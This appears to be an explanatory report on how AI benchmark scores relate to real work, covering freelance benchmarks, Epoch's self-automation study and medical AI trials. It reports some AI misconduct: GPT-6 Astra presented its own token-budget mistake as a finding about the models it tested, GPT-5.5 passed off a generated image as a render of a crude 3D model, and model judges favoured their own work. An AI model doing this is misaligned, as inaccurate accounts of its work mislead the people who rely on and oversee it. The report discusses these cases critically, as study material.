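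That comparison dates from 2025, and AI has since become much better at some tasks on a screen. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test by Epoch AI in which models play the strategy game *Slay the Spire*. In six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. Because the game is almost ten years old and models have a lot of information about it, the researchers also tested models on its 2026 sequel. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 35% of games at the sequel's hardest setting, where top human players win about 95%. The result is a good reason not to apply the factor of 40 to 100 to current models, although a card game is different from office work.

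### Real freelance projects

Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) created the Remote Labor Index to find out how far progress on research benchmarks leads to the automation of paid work. It was a joint project of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index contains 240 projects worth a total of $144,000, from 358 freelancers.

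*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes the projects in more detail. Freelancers had already completed them for clients on Upwork, and reported spending an average of 29 hours on each. One project was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of its features, and another was to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments. The AI gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what the freelancer delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they consider the AI's work at least as good.

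The best agent had a rate of 2.5% in October 2025, or 6 of the 240 projects. Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or about 38 projects, in the Center for AI Safety's 2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The Decoder's article on the update gives 16.1%.) Opus 4.8 came second with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 third with 6.3%. The margin of error for Fable 5 is about 5 points either way, so the rise since 2025 is too large to be chance.

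Some of the rise may come from better elicitation. In the first evaluations, agents had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. They now get up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticises the work until it approves the result or the budget runs out. Fable 5 also had $150 per project instead of the usual $50, because it costs more to run. However, Brand and Burnham report that Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the evaluators had extended the time limit and installed more software. This suggests better models account for much of the later increase, although only a test of older models in the newest set-up could separate the two causes.

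The results also conflict with the main assumption behind time horizons, that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. On the Remote Labor Index, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as human time increased. A flat success rate of 16% never crosses 50%, so there is no time horizon to report. The Center for AI Safety says AI still cannot do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but finishes some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours.

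Even in software, longer tasks may not always be harder for AI. METR mentions that OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a job in SWE-Lancer, a set of paid software tasks, and a model's chance of completing it. Price should roughly reflect hours of work, and METR's researcher did not know why it failed to predict success. A time horizon is therefore useful only for a set of tasks where someone has checked that the longer ones are harder for AI.

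### What happened when AI judged the projects

Human evaluation is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to compare the AI's work with the freelancer's. The researchers adjusted the judge's threshold until its overall result for four older models matched the human result of 3.3%. They then tried it on two newer models.

| Model | Rate according to people | Rate according to the AI judge |
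|---|---|---|
| Four older models combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge overstated the new scores by a factor of two to three but mostly ranked the models correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The Center concludes that an AI judge can track relative progress but can't replace people for measuring absolute performance. However, an AI judge can also distort relative progress. Opus 4.8 did about two and a half times as well as the older models together when people did the scoring, but almost six times as well based on the AI judge's scores.

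One of the projects shows how such errors arise. A client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model and an attractive picture that it had made separately with an image generator. To notice this, a judge has to inspect the 3D model in professional software, which current agents are bad at using. The judge thus shares some of the workers' weaknesses. A threshold that suits one generation of AI models may be too lenient for the next, whose faulty work looks better.

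### Does more context make the tasks harder?

GPT-5.2 scored much higher on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, than on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval's 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations and take professionals about seven hours on average. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and can call a tie. According to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting won or tied 71% of these comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety gives GPT-5.2 a rate of 2.5%.

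The pass mark cannot explain much of this difference, because both tests pass work that is at least as good as a professional's. Brand and Burnham point to the kind of work and its length. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing tasks, and the output is typically an office document. The Remote Labor Index consists mostly of projects involving images, video, sound and 3D models, partly because its designers chose projects whose results people could judge by looking or listening. The harnesses of the time were also poorly suited to such work. GPT-5.2's score on either test (71% on GDPval, 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index) is therefore weak evidence of how well it could do the kind of work in the other.

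Both tests supply only what the task requires, so the amount of background material does not explain the difference. Office workers usually have to find the relevant information among many other files. APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor, imitates this with folders that contain duplicate files and unrelated projects.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Average human time | Information supplied | Best result, February 2026 |
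|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Office tasks in 44 occupations | 7 hours | Only what the task needs | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | Much more than the task needs | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly multimedia projects | 29 hours | Only what the task needs | 4% |

AA-Briefcase, a newer benchmark, goes further than APEX-Agents. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes its 91 tasks, which come from projects that last several weeks and require the model to work through thousands of files, including emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. Fable 5 met the largest share of the requirements, but it met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks.

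These results fit the idea that models struggle to find what matters in a large amount of material, but they are weak evidence for it because the benchmarks also differ in their tasks and pass marks, and APEX-Agents uses tasks designed to be hard for models. A better test would give the same model the same task twice, once with only the necessary files and once with irrelevant files added.

None of the three benchmarks in the table lets the AI ask the client a question or revise its work after feedback. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even AI with very high scores would change jobs more than replace them, with people spending more of their time delegating and checking work.

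### Tests with deliberately hard tasks

GDPval's designers chose occupations from the industries that contribute most to the US economy. GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, instead covers fields where its designers expect the most advanced AI to matter most, including chip design, law, finance, materials science and AI research itself. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulty of the benchmark's 206 tasks as its most notable feature. The best model scored 12% on the day of release. By late November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 16.4%.

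Hard tasks are useful for comparing strong models, because a test that every model passes cannot separate them. But they also make absolute scores hard to interpret. Suppose a model can do 900 of 1,000 ordinary finance tasks. If a designer builds a test from the 100 tasks it fails and 20 of those it passes, the model scores 17%. Treating that score as the model's success rate in finance would understate the rate by more than 70 percentage points. The example is extreme, but METR says it mostly creates tasks that models cannot yet do and may manage within a year or two.

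Scores on GDPx are also low because Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have safety classifiers, programs that block some requests about biology, cybersecurity and AI alignment. A blocked task lowers the score even if the model could have done it. Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking without these fields, and regard either ranking as defensible. A biologist whose requests are blocked needs the ranking that counts refusals. The second ranking is fairer for comparing models in the remaining fields, but it doesn't measure how much a model understands about biology.

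A low score can therefore mean that the model lacks ability, that the pass mark is strict, or that the designers picked hard tasks. Evaluators can test the effect of the pass mark by grading the same work by two standards, as METR did with code patches. They can test the effect of task selection by grading the model on a random sample of ordinary work from the same field, using the original standard. If the model still does badly on ordinary work by a reasonable standard, with adequate tools and no refusals, lower ability is the most likely explanation.

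### How pass marks can hide progress

Many tests of professional work use a rubric, a list of requirements that the work has to meet. Some give partial credit for each requirement met, while others count a task as passed only if the work meets all of them. The same progress can look very different under the two methods.

Suppose a task has $n$ requirements and the model meets each with probability $q$, independently of the others. Under partial credit, its expected score is $q$. Under an all-or-nothing rule, it passes with probability

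$$q^n.$$

| Requirements met | Tasks passed, 10 requirements each | Tasks passed, 20 requirements each |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 1% |
| 85% | 20% | 4% |
| 90% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |

If a model must meet all 20 of a task's requirements to pass, improving from 80% to 85% on each requirement raises its pass rate by only 3 points, while improving from 90% to 95% raises it by 24. Steady improvement would therefore look like almost no progress and then a sudden breakthrough to anyone who watched only the pass rate. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. In real work they tend to cluster on the same tasks, so pass rates are usually higher than the calculation predicts and the jump is less steep. But it still shows how Fable 5 could lead AA-Briefcase on partial credit and complete only 3% of its tasks.

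The same arithmetic can make a small improvement look dramatic. With 20 requirements, a model that goes from meeting 90% of them to meeting 93% roughly doubles its pass rate. The Remote Labor Index uses an overall comparison, not a rubric, but if each project had 20 independent requirements, the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% would correspond to meeting about 91% of them, up from 83%. The sixfold increase in acceptable projects is real and matters to clients, but it doesn't mean that the underlying skill increased sixfold.

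Whether to give partial credit or count only complete success depends on what happens to imperfect work. Partial credit gives a rough idea of a draft's worth if an experienced person checks and repairs everything, but only complete success counts if nobody does. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a legal benchmark in which a serious factual error, such as an invented citation, reduces a task's score to zero. This is harsh, but it matches how a court would treat a lawyer who submitted an invented citation.

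Partial credit can be misleading because a model may earn most of its points from the easy requirements. For example, a model that formats a report perfectly but gets the conclusion wrong could score high and still be useless.

### Epoch's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI used its own staff's work to test how close AI is to replacing them. In a first attempt, *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher gave AI agents three tasks that Epoch staff had done, and the agents failed all three. In October 2026 Epoch published a larger study of six models and 11 tasks. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model got about as much context as a new employee, and its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt per task and no human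 help.

Epoch's staff graded the models' work by hand against the standard they apply to colleagues. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch could safely hand over the task only if a model scored 100%. The models may have met the easier requirements first, so Hong and colleagues warn against reading the score as 65% of the way to automation.

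The models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worse on tasks requiring judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens (the units of text they produce), so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a cluttered chart. To fix either mistake, a person would have to know enough to notice it.

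Epoch's selection of tasks makes AI look somewhat worse than it is. Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If the task had stayed in and Fable 5.1 had scored 100% on it, the model's average would have risen only from 65% to about 68%, but the number of tasks fit for automation would have gone from none to one. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI has mastered, the study will always find that AI can't do the remaining ones, however much of the job AI already does.

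Epoch tested newer models in November, and Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 about 82%. If the October and November results are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose 17 points in a few weeks, but the number of tasks that met the standard stayed at zero.

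Two Claude models analysed a data centre at a contractor's level, so a lower but still realistic pass mark would have produced some successes. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is another reason to be careful with AI judges.

The 17-point gap is surprising because GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 nearly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into this single measure of general capability, and fits a curve that gives a model's expected score on each benchmark from its index number. Like the model of ImageNet scores that assumed a single skill, this method treats two systems with the same index number as equally good at everything. Fable 5.2's lead on Epoch's own work suggests that the index doesn't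 measure something that matters there, perhaps the judgement that open-ended tasks require.

The lead could also depend on a few tasks. In a set of 11, like October's, a model that scored about 60 points higher on three tasks and tied on the other eight would lead by about 17 points on average. In October, GPT-6 Astra was 3 points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index, but the two tied on Epoch's tasks.

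GPT-6.2 Astra comes first on other tests of professional work. It leads Fable 5.2 by 2.9 points on GDPx, but with only 206 tasks, that gap could easily be chance. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI also puts it 5.5 points ahead on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments that gives partial credit. Those two scores are not fully comparable, because Astra's covers all 122 tasks and Fable 5.2's covers only 113. Neither model is clearly better at professional work in general. A firm choosing between them should try both on a sample of its own tasks and mark the results by the standard it applies to its staff.

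## What happened when medical AI met real patients and hospitals?

When AI does worse at real work than on a benchmark, usually both the cases and the people using the AI have changed. Studies of office work rarely separate these two changes, but medical studies sometimes can. Researchers can use hospital records to run one model on patients from several hospitals, which changes the patient population. In trials, they can also give a model the same cases directly and through a person, which changes only the user.

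### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often struggle to recognise sepsis in time. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that calculates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and measured an AUC of 0.63. Patients had sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. With alerts set at a score of 6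 or more, the model caught 33% of these cases, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Of the 843 cases it caught, 183 involved patients who had not received antibiotics in time, the group an alert could have helped most.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh blames the tool's lower accuracy on how Epic defined sepsis rather than on differences between Michigan's patients and Epic's. Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and billing practice varies. It also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, add that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who already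 suspected sepsis could therefore raise the patient's score by starting treatment.

The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores produced after doctors had acted. Singh accepts that Epic's analysis was correct by its own definition. The best-known case of a medical model failing in a new hospital therefore partly reflects a change in what counted as the right answer, and the two AUCs alone don't show how much of the difference came from the patients. To measure that, researchers have to keep the definition fixed and change only the hospital.

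### The same model in four health systems

In a 2026 study of 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, Wong and colleagues tested Epic's original sepsis model and version 2, which Epic released in 2022 to fix the original's problems. They used the same definition of sepsis in all four systems.

The original model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a wider range for earlier outside tests, from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83. Michigan's 0.63 was therefore no more typical than Epic's own figures. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* mentions that some hospitals had reported success with the tool, and they may well have been right about their own patients.

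Version 2 did better than the original at every site. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for it, and the outside test found 0.82 to 0.92, so this time the developer's claim held up. But AUC only measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. A hospital also has to choose a score at which to alert staff, and the right choice varied a lot.

| Health system | AUC of version 2 | Visits with sepsis | Alert score that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
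|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases if it had used Emory's alert score of 37, and Emory's staff would have received many more false alarms with Michigan's score of 14. These differences remained even though each health system had adjusted the model to its own past patients.

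MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than in Oregon. The reason is mostly that sepsis was rarer there. If a model catches a share $s$ of sepsis cases and correctly leaves alone a share $c$ of other patients, and a share $\pi$ of all patients have sepsis, then the share of flagged patients who have it is

$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)}.$$

At MetroHealth, $s$ was 0.60, $c$ was 0.96 and $\pi$ was 0.018, so about 22% of flagged patients would be expected to have sepsis, close to the measured 20%. With Oregon's sepsis rate of 6.4% and the same model accuracy, about half would have had it. A change of population can therefore more than double the share of alerts that are correct, or halve it, even if the model recognises the disease equally well.

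The good AUCs also leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available. The researchers excluded them on Epic's advice, which removed 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### When the public asks a chatbot

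*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which the patients stayed the same. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including a common cold, gallstones and bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

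The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK, gave each up to two scenarios, and asked what they would do and which conditions they had in mind. They randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models.

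| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned a relevant condition in conversation with a participant | Chose the right response when given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If chatbot users named one in a third of cases, the control group did so in about 47%.

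Some participants never gave the chatbots all the information. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's first message described only part of the problem. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later.

Even more information was lost between the chatbots' replies and the participants' final answers. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of conversations, but participants listed one only about half as often. The chatbots named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct, so participants had to choose among them. Of the conditions they wrote down, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

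The drop from about 95% to 34% somewhat overstates the problem. An answer counted as correct if it contained at least one condition from the doctors' list, which favours long answers, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. When choosing how to respond, models and participants each gave a single answer, and the models alone averaged 56.3% while people with chatbots averaged about 43%. That drop is smaller but matters more, because a patient who can't name gallstones but goes to the right clinic will still get treatment.

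Two participants described the brain bleed to GPT-4o in similar terms and got opposite advice. Newsmax's *Study* (2026) contrasts their wording: one wrote of the "worst headache ever" and the other of a "terrible" one. But only the participant whom the chatbot sent to hospital had also mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, an important warning sign. A doctor would have asked the other participant whether theirs did too.

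These participants were acting out illnesses they didn't have. In CNA Lifestyle's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, the Stanford researcher Ethan Goh points out that people may talk differently about their own health. Someone with real gallstones knows where it hurts and doesn't have to find that detail in a page of text, but may be frightened or in too much pain to type. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

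### Could an exam or a simulated patient have predicted the results?

Bean and colleagues also checked whether a developer could have detected the problem with simpler tests. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, and compared each model's score with its users' results on each scenario. The exam scores were nearly always higher than the users' results and largely unrelated to them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

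Simulated patients were little better as a guide to how real people would do. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations with the three chatbots. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people, and chose the right response in 57.3%. Their choices of response also varied much less than those of real people given the same scenario. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose correctly or all ten chose wrongly.

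Each extra point in the simulation went with only 0.20 to 0.33 extra points among real users for the choice of response, and with none for naming conditions. If simulations predicted human results perfectly, it would be one point. With ten scenarios per model, the margins of error are wide, at 0.25 to 0.51, so the study could have missed a moderate relation. Some conditions also had very few exam questions, such as tinnitus with six. There is good evidence that neither the simulations nor the exam questions give the right level of performance with real users. The evidence on whether they could rank chatbots is much weaker, because the study compared only three.

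### Have newer chatbots solved the problem?

All three models date from 2024. OpenAI told CNA Lifestyle that it had retired its model used in the trial, and that its current models are significantly better at answering health questions. That is plausible, but OpenAI was citing internal tests of models, and the trial had shown that such tests can reveal little about users.

Progress is also uneven in tests of models alone. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (April 2026) gave each chatbot 112 descriptions of psychiatric problems and scored whether it recommended help with the right urgency. GPT-4o was right 42.0% of the time, GPT-5 45.5% and GPT-5.4 42.9%, differences that could easily be chance. All three recognised all 28 of the most urgent cases, and on average they treated problems as more urgent than they were. The low scores therefore mostly reflect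 excessive caution, which wastes appointments but is rarely fatal. People in the Oxford trial tended to make the more dangerous mistake of underestimating urgency.

OpenAI objects to tests like this that allow only one reply. In response to a critical study of ChatGPT Health, its health chatbot, it said the product is meant for conversations in which people ask follow-up questions and add context (Advisory Board, 2026). *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) makes a related argument about test format. But participants in the Oxford trial could send as many messages as they liked and still did badly. A conversation probably helps only if the chatbot asks about symptoms the patient has left out.

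Google has tried a chatbot for this task. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the chatbot questioned 98 patients while physicians watched every conversation. The physicians never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, although they corrected or added to as many as six. Even so, the true rate of such stops could be about 3%. Google's parent company paid for the study, which took place at one hospital and had no comparison group. It is evidence that close supervision can make such a chatbot safe enough to study, but not that patients are better informed than they would be with a search engine. Newsmax reports that the Oxford team plans to repeat its own trial over time and in other countries and languages.

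### Better notes in Kenya

Clinicians know which symptoms matter, so they might use AI better than the public does. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that checks clinicians' electronic notes for mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits.

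The design of the tool seems to have mattered a lot. In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button to get advice, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The new version ran automatically whenever a clinician finished a section of the notes. A green tick meant no concerns, a yellow bell marked advice the clinician could ignore, and a red warning marked advice the clinician had to acknowledge before going on. Penda had considered checking the notes only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed. A slower model with a higher benchmark score might have helped less, because its advice would have arrived too late.

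However, patients in the two groups reported similar outcomes. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the study's authors worked for Penda or OpenAI.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues have since tested the tool's effect on patients more rigorously in a randomised trial at Penda, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. In 2025 they assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and followed 9,347 of their patients for two weeks. Experts again preferred the notes written with AI, and the odds that they rated the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high as for notes written without it. But treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it.

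Those raw percentages slightly favour working without AI, but the adjusted result favours using it. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. For example, one clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that AI cut the odds of treatment failure by 23%, with an interval from a 45% cut to an 8% increase. They conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

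The trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit. About 98% of patients recovered without AI, so there was little room for improvement. If the tool prevented a quarter of failures, cutting the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.5%, a trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, by a standard calculation. That is more than twice as many per group as Penda's trial had. The model cost 4 cents per patient, so even this small effect could be good value.

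A tool can also save individual patients without noticeably changing the average. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Penda clinician who says she would have sent a seriously ill child home if AI Consult hadn't warned her. A specialist later confirmed the diagnosis.

### Who can judge whether care improved?

In both Kenyan studies, the experts who saw an improvement were judging from clinicians' notes. Notes can improve because the care was better or because AI helped the clinician write a more complete and consistent record. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, designed a study in Nigeria that could distinguish between these explanations.

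At two clinics in the city of Kano, health workers examined 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each, and revised it after reading feedback from a language model. A physician then examined each patient independently and provided the actual treatment. Later the physician compared the health worker's two plans without knowing which was written after the AI feedback. The researchers limited this comparison to the 491 patients seen after they fixed a software fault that had always shown the unassisted plan first.

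In response to the feedback, health workers revised their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%, and they were very satisfied with the advice. Academic doctors who read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The feedback led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have come back negative, but also to order more tests for urinary infections and anaemia that came back negative. It did not significantly increase the number of cases they found.

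Missing information explains only a small part of this. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms the physician had recorded, its advice improved, but only enough to close a small fraction of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. The health workers also followed only about a third of the advice, and they were only slightly better than chance at choosing the recommendations that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

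Other clinicians also struggle to tell good advice from bad. At Penda, experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which AI Consult had raised a red warning. They rated 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate or mostly so, but clinicians fully followed it in only 19.5% of cases, and the experts considered the clinician's decision justified in just 28.4%. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes the opposite mistake, trusting bad advice. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions about skin conditions before and after seeing a model's answer, without knowing that some of the answers or citations were wrong. They became more accurate overall but accepted some of the model's errors. Keeping a person in charge is therefore not enough to prevent mistakes, and a model's accuracy is a poor guide to which kind of mistake that person will make.

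### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

AI has done better where people don't have to describe a case to it. In breast cancer screening, the model works from the same images as the radiologists, so a woman doesn't need to know which symptoms matter. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports on a Swedish randomised trial with about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the standard method of two radiologists without AI. The AI group had no more false alarms, and in interim results AI had cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

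This is much stronger evidence than a benchmark score, because it measures what radiologists and AI achieved together in routine screening. But detection is only a step towards the goal of preventing deaths. Cancers that doctors found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference could be due to chance.

A rough calculation shows why the two results differ so much. For every 74 cancers that screening found without AI, doctors found another 26 before the next screening. If both groups were the same size, the trial's figures imply about 95 cancers found at screening with AI and 23 afterwards. AI therefore led to about 21 more cancers being found at screening, but only about three fewer afterwards. Some of the other 18 might have been found at a later screening, when treatment is harder, and some might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up is needed to show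 how many women benefited.

### Would stating the assumptions have helped?

In May 2026, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues argued in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* that health benchmarks mislead mainly because their designers leave assumptions unstated. They want designers to fill in a form called the BenchmarkCard, with questions such as who wrote the cases and whether the model or a person makes the final decision. A hospital could then compare the answers with its own situation.

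They distinguish task assumptions, which concern the conversation with the model, from outcome assumptions, which concern what people do afterwards and whether it helps. They think a better benchmark can deal with the task assumptions, but outcome assumptions require studies of real behaviour.

As an illustration, Raman and colleagues reanalysed the Oxford trial. The models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they got the doctors' full description, in 83% when they got a single message in a participant's own words, and in 64% over a whole conversation. Participants' final answers included a relevant condition in 34% of cases. They attribute the drop from 95% to 64% to the task and the drop from 64% to 34% to the outcome, and conclude that better benchmarks could close only about half of the gap. The models also did 19 points worse over a conversation than with a single message,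 which is evidence against the idea that follow-up messages would improve their performance, at least for models from 2024.

The even split depends on the order in which the losses are calculated, as did the decompositions of performance drops in an earlier section. Participants kept about 53% of the correct suggestions, since 34 is 53% of 64. If they had kept the same share of the models' original 95%, their choices would have accounted for about 45 points of the drop and the conversation for only about 16. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the order matters for individual assumptions, but it can also change the share of the gap that they think benchmarks cannot capture.

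The 30 points partly reflect the chatbots' suggestions, not only human behaviour. Most of the suggestions were wrong, so participants who followed all of them would have ended up with a long and confusing list. A benchmark could test whether a chatbot puts the right condition first and explains why. *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (2026), an article about the same work, instead attributes the 30 points to whether patients follow the model's advice, which it says no benchmark can observe.

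The approach fits most of the other cases too, although checking an assumption takes very different amounts of work.

| Case | Assumption behind the favourable result | What it takes to check |
|---|---|---|
| Original Epic model | Sepsis begins when a clinician acts | Existing records and another definition |
| Epic version 2 | An alert score that works in one hospital works in another | A hospital's own recent records |
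| Chatbots for the public | People describe every important symptom and recognise the best suggestion | A trial with real users |
| AI Consult in Kenya | Better notes lead to better recovery | Follow-up of many thousands of patients |
| AI feedback in Nigeria | A doctor can judge care from the notes | A second examination of each patient |
| Mammography | Extra cancers found at screening are ones that would have caused harm | Years of follow-up |

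The original Epic model is an exception to the rule that checking outcome assumptions requires new studies of behaviour. Its definition of sepsis was an outcome assumption, and the Michigan team exposed the problem with it using records the hospital already had. Buyers might have learned of the problem even earlier from a card stating that onset meant the time of a clinician's order.

A BenchmarkCard would have been less useful for predicting success. The mammography system also moved from stored images to working radiologists, and a list of the differences would not have shown that it would do well there. Raman and colleagues accept that nobody has yet tested whether BenchmarkCards improve decisions. They argue that checking assumptions need not be too burdensome, because a few samples from the new setting are enough to test assumptions about the task. A few samples may be enough to check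 how patients phrase their questions, but Penda's trial followed more than 9,000 patients and still could not determine whether better notes had made them healthier.

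## Do tests of dangerous capabilities predict what people could do?

AI developers and governments test whether models could help someone build a biological weapon, break into computer systems or manipulate voters. A hospital can check its sepsis alerts against what happened to its patients, but researchers can't check a weapons test by letting people try to build a weapon. They have to use safer substitutes, such as written questions, laboratory exercises and experiments on political opinions.

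These substitutes can be wrong in either direction. A test overstates the danger if a model answers expert questions well but a beginner can't use its answers. It understates the danger if a determined user could get more out of the model than the testers did. Overstatement may keep a useful model from biologists and doctors, while understatement may lead a company to release a dangerous one. The second mistake is less serious if the company can correct it. In a note published by METR (2026), a researcher argues that a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs itself if later evidence looks worrying. It can't do this once people have downloaded the model.

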